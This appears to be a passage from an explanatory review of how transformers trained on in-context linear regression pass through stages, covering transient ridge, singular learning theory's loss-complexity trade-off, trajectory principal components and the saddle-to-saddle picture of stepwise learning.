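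For any finite list of tasks, the memorising method has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution. With very short lists, the transformers learned it directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first came close to ridge regression, then moved away from it. Their loss on prompts with new tasks fell at first, then began to rise after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Transformers trained on 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended at 150,000 steps. With 182 and 256 tasks, the final models were between ridge regression and the memorising method.

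Panwar and colleagues had earlier noticed the temporary improvement on new tasks. Carroll and colleagues call it transient ridge and set out to explain why training would find the less accurate solution first.

### Loss against complexity

Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models in which many different weights give the same function. In Bayesian inference, each region of weight space has a probability given the data. For a region around a good solution, the negative logarithm of this probability is, up to a shared constant,

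$$F \approx n\,\ell + C \ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples, $\ell$ is the solution's loss and $C$ is its local learning coefficient. A smaller $F$ means a more probable region. With few samples, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss, but the loss term grows faster, so the more accurate solution eventually takes over.

If two solutions have losses that differ by 0.01 and coefficients that differ by 50, the formula favours the simple one until $n/\ln n$ exceeds $50/0.01 = 5{,}000$, at about 55,000 samples. If the loss gap is only 0.005, the preference switches at about 117,000 samples.

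For transient ridge, the theory suggests that memorising a very short list of tasks is both simpler and more accurate than general regression, so there is no reason to learn ridge regression first. Memorising a longer list requires a more complex solution and gains less accuracy, so the model should switch later. The measurements mostly fit this explanation. The loss gap between the two ideal methods shrank as the list grew. The estimated coefficient of the fully trained memorising models increased with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the list length where transient ridge first appeared. But it stopped increasing above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these transformers may not have fully memorised the tasks.

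This evidence compares finished models, so it does not directly show a trade-off during training. The researchers also estimated the coefficient throughout each run. For some of the shorter lists that produced a transient, it spiked around the time the model moved away from ridge regression, as the theory suggests. With longer lists the spike was weaker or absent, possibly because the model was also simplifying internally at that time, as in LR3 and LR4.

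The results also conflict directly with the Bayesian formula, which predicts that every finite list of tasks should eventually favour memorisation. The transformers trained on at least 362 tasks showed no sign of this. They may have lacked the capacity to memorise the list accurately enough, needed more training, or lost the ability to reorganise after many of their weights had gone to zero. Smaller transformers stopped memorising at slightly shorter lists, which suggests that capacity plays a part, but the experiments do not establish which explanation is correct. Nobody has derived a corresponding formula for gradient descent, which is not Bayesian inference.

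*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It uses the same trade-off to predict that training should progress from simple strategies with poor results to complex ones with better results.

### One repeated task in linear attention

Zhang and colleagues studied memorisation in a much simpler model, linear attention with merged key-query weights and eight heads. They gave a share of the prompts the same task vector and drew a new one for each remaining prompt. The share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The inputs had four dimensions with equal variance, and each prompt contained 31 examples.

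A short calculation shows how this layer can store a task. With a repeated task vector, the weights that let a head's value depend on the input no longer stay at zero. Write the value at example $n$ as $v\,y_n + r\cdot x_n$, where $r$ is the vector of these extra weights. In a long prompt, a head with merged matrix $U$ then outputs approximately

$$(v\,w + r)^\top \Lambda U x_q .$$

If $U = \Lambda^{-1}$, this equals $(v\,w + r)\cdot x_q$. With $v=1$ and $r=0$, the head uses the task vector inferred from the prompt. With $v=0$ and $r$ equal to the repeated task vector, it ignores the example outputs and uses the task vector stored in its weights. A single head can also mix the two. Other extra weights let the score depend on the outputs, which gives the layer further ways to respond to the prompt.

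Memorisation can help even though the layer can learn every task in context, because the in-context solution leaves an error of about 0.14 with 31 examples. In the experiment, the loss still dropped abruptly. With a larger share of repeated tasks, both the training loss and the loss on the repeated task were lower immediately after the first drop.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that even linear attention can combine both kinds of learning when both reduce the training loss. It is not a small-scale version of transient ridge, because the layer had one task to memorise among an unlimited supply of new ones. Zhang and colleagues also reported how far the loss fell, not a general solution that later disappeared. They left the training equations for the mixed case to future work.

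### Principal components of the training trajectory

Carroll and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 prompts, at all 16 positions. These 8,192 numbers make each checkpoint a point in 8,192-dimensional space, and each run a path through that space. The researchers pooled the paths from all 24 runs and computed the directions in which the points varied most.

These directions are principal components of the training trajectory. They describe how a model's predictions change during training and differ between runs. In the linear theory, principal components are instead directions in input space. The second component of a trajectory therefore does not correspond to the second head in linear attention or to the direction that head learns.

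In the pooled data, the second component turned out to separate memorisation from ridge regression. Plotted in the plane of the first two components, the runs with intermediate numbers of tasks curved towards the point for ridge regression before turning towards memorisation. But such a curve can appear even if nothing meaningful happened. Suppose a model's predictions simply wander at random in a space with very many dimensions. Checkpoints that are close in time are still close together, and distant ones are far apart, so the largest variation is a slow drift from one end of the run to the other. For a long random walk of duration $T$, the first two components are proportional to

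$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right) = 2\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right) - 1 .$$

Plotting the second principal component of a random walk against the first gives a smooth parabola with a turning point halfway through. Higher components give more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves. The first component of such a walk accounts for about 61% of the variation, so a large first component is not evidence of organised learning either. The first component accounted for 65% in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues.

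Carroll and colleagues trusted the turn towards ridge regression only because other evidence supported it. The turning points of the second component coincided with the lowest loss on new tasks, which they measured separately. They also calculated the components without the two ideal methods, then placed these in the plane. Predictions based on two to four examples, where memorisation and ridge regression differ strongly, contributed most to the second component. Some details are less secure because the first two components covered only 27.5% of the variation, and checkpoints at equal time intervals gave noticeably different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training.

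In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues also used trajectories to check their stage boundaries. They counted a turning point only if it appeared at the same time in every plot of two components. Three such points, at about 2,500, 34,500 and 106,000 steps, were fairly near the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. A fourth, at 169,000, was in the middle of LR4. The trajectories therefore give some support to the first three boundaries but little to the last.

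### Comparison with the linear theory

The inputs in these experiments make it hard to test whether LR1 to LR5 are a sequence of saddles like the one in linear attention. In both transformer studies, the inputs varied equally in every direction, so all the eigenvalues of the input covariance were equal and the linear theory predicts no order for learning the directions. Rank-one heads can still learn equal directions at different times if their random starting weights differ, but the heads here were much larger. In the transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, 64 internal dimensions were split among four heads, so each head had 16 key-query pairs, enough to learn all four input directions. For this model, the linear theory would predict one plateau and one main drop in the loss.

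LR2 could correspond to that drop, since the model goes from ignoring the examples to using them and its estimated complexity increases. The later stages fit less well. In the saddle-to-saddle picture, training adds directions or units and the learned function becomes more complex, whereas the local learning coefficient falls in LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories of stepwise learning do not explain this. The Bayesian formula favours the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, but it doesn't explain why the model would first settle on the more complex one.

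In transient ridge, the transformers of Carroll and colleagues lost a general method they had already learned, and their predictions for new tasks became worse. This also differs from the linear theory, where linear attention keeps the earlier principal components at full strength when it learns a new one, and its predictions for new tasks improve on average.

The training conditions also differ. Carroll and colleagues used ordinary starting weights instead of very small ones. Both groups used Adam, and the account of heads growing one at a time may not hold for that optimizer. The learning rate rose during the first 250,000 steps in one study and the first 50,000 in the other. This may partly explain the timing of the stages, but neither group varied the learning rate schedule to test it.

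There is also no evidence that the whole transformer is near a saddle at the stage boundaries. A plateau in the local learning coefficient does not imply a vanishing gradient. Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis is that parts of the model may be at rest with respect to parts of the data.

A more direct test would train the same transformer on inputs with unequal variances, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At each checkpoint, researchers could keep the examples fixed, vary the query along one eigenvector at a time and measure how much of the correct slope the model reproduces. If the linear theory carries over, the direction with the largest variance should reach half of its final response first. Each direction should be measured against its own final response because noise makes even the best predictor shrink its slope estimates more in low-variance directions. Repeating the experiment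 with smaller initial weights would show whether the gaps between directions widen as the theory predicts.

Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious. They think heads may specialise through symmetry breaking, in which interchangeable heads take on different roles, but that the link to saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

### Sharp drops from gradual changes

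A clear drop in the loss does not show that one component changed suddenly. In the copying-head experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, the sharp improvement came from many gradual contributions that largely added together.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose eight heads in the first layer each raise the score that a second-layer head gives to the one relevant position among 100. If their contributions add up to $s$ and the other scores are zero, softmax gives the relevant position a weight of $e^s/(e^s+99)$. Let the model's output be this weight times the correct answer, and let all eight contributions grow steadily from 0 to 1:

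| Contribution of each head | Weight on the relevant position | Loss, relative to answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 97% | 0.001 |

Most of the drop happens while the contributions rise from 0.25 to 0.75, although every head changes at the same steady rate throughout. Switching off any one head once the contributions reach 0.75 would triple the loss, to about 0.12, so someone who tested only one head might wrongly credit it with the whole transition.

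Changes inside a network can also begin before its behaviour changes. In a two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues found that heads that later worked together to copy patterns began reading from and writing to the same internal directions before the change appeared in the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns.

In rank-one linear attention, the evidence that heads grow one at a time comes from the weights, which researchers can compare with known eigenvectors at every drop in the loss. The local learning coefficient describes the whole transformer, so a change in it does not identify a particular head. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective, because researchers detect transitions after training and then match them to known events. They know of no case in which researchers have used it to predict a transition.
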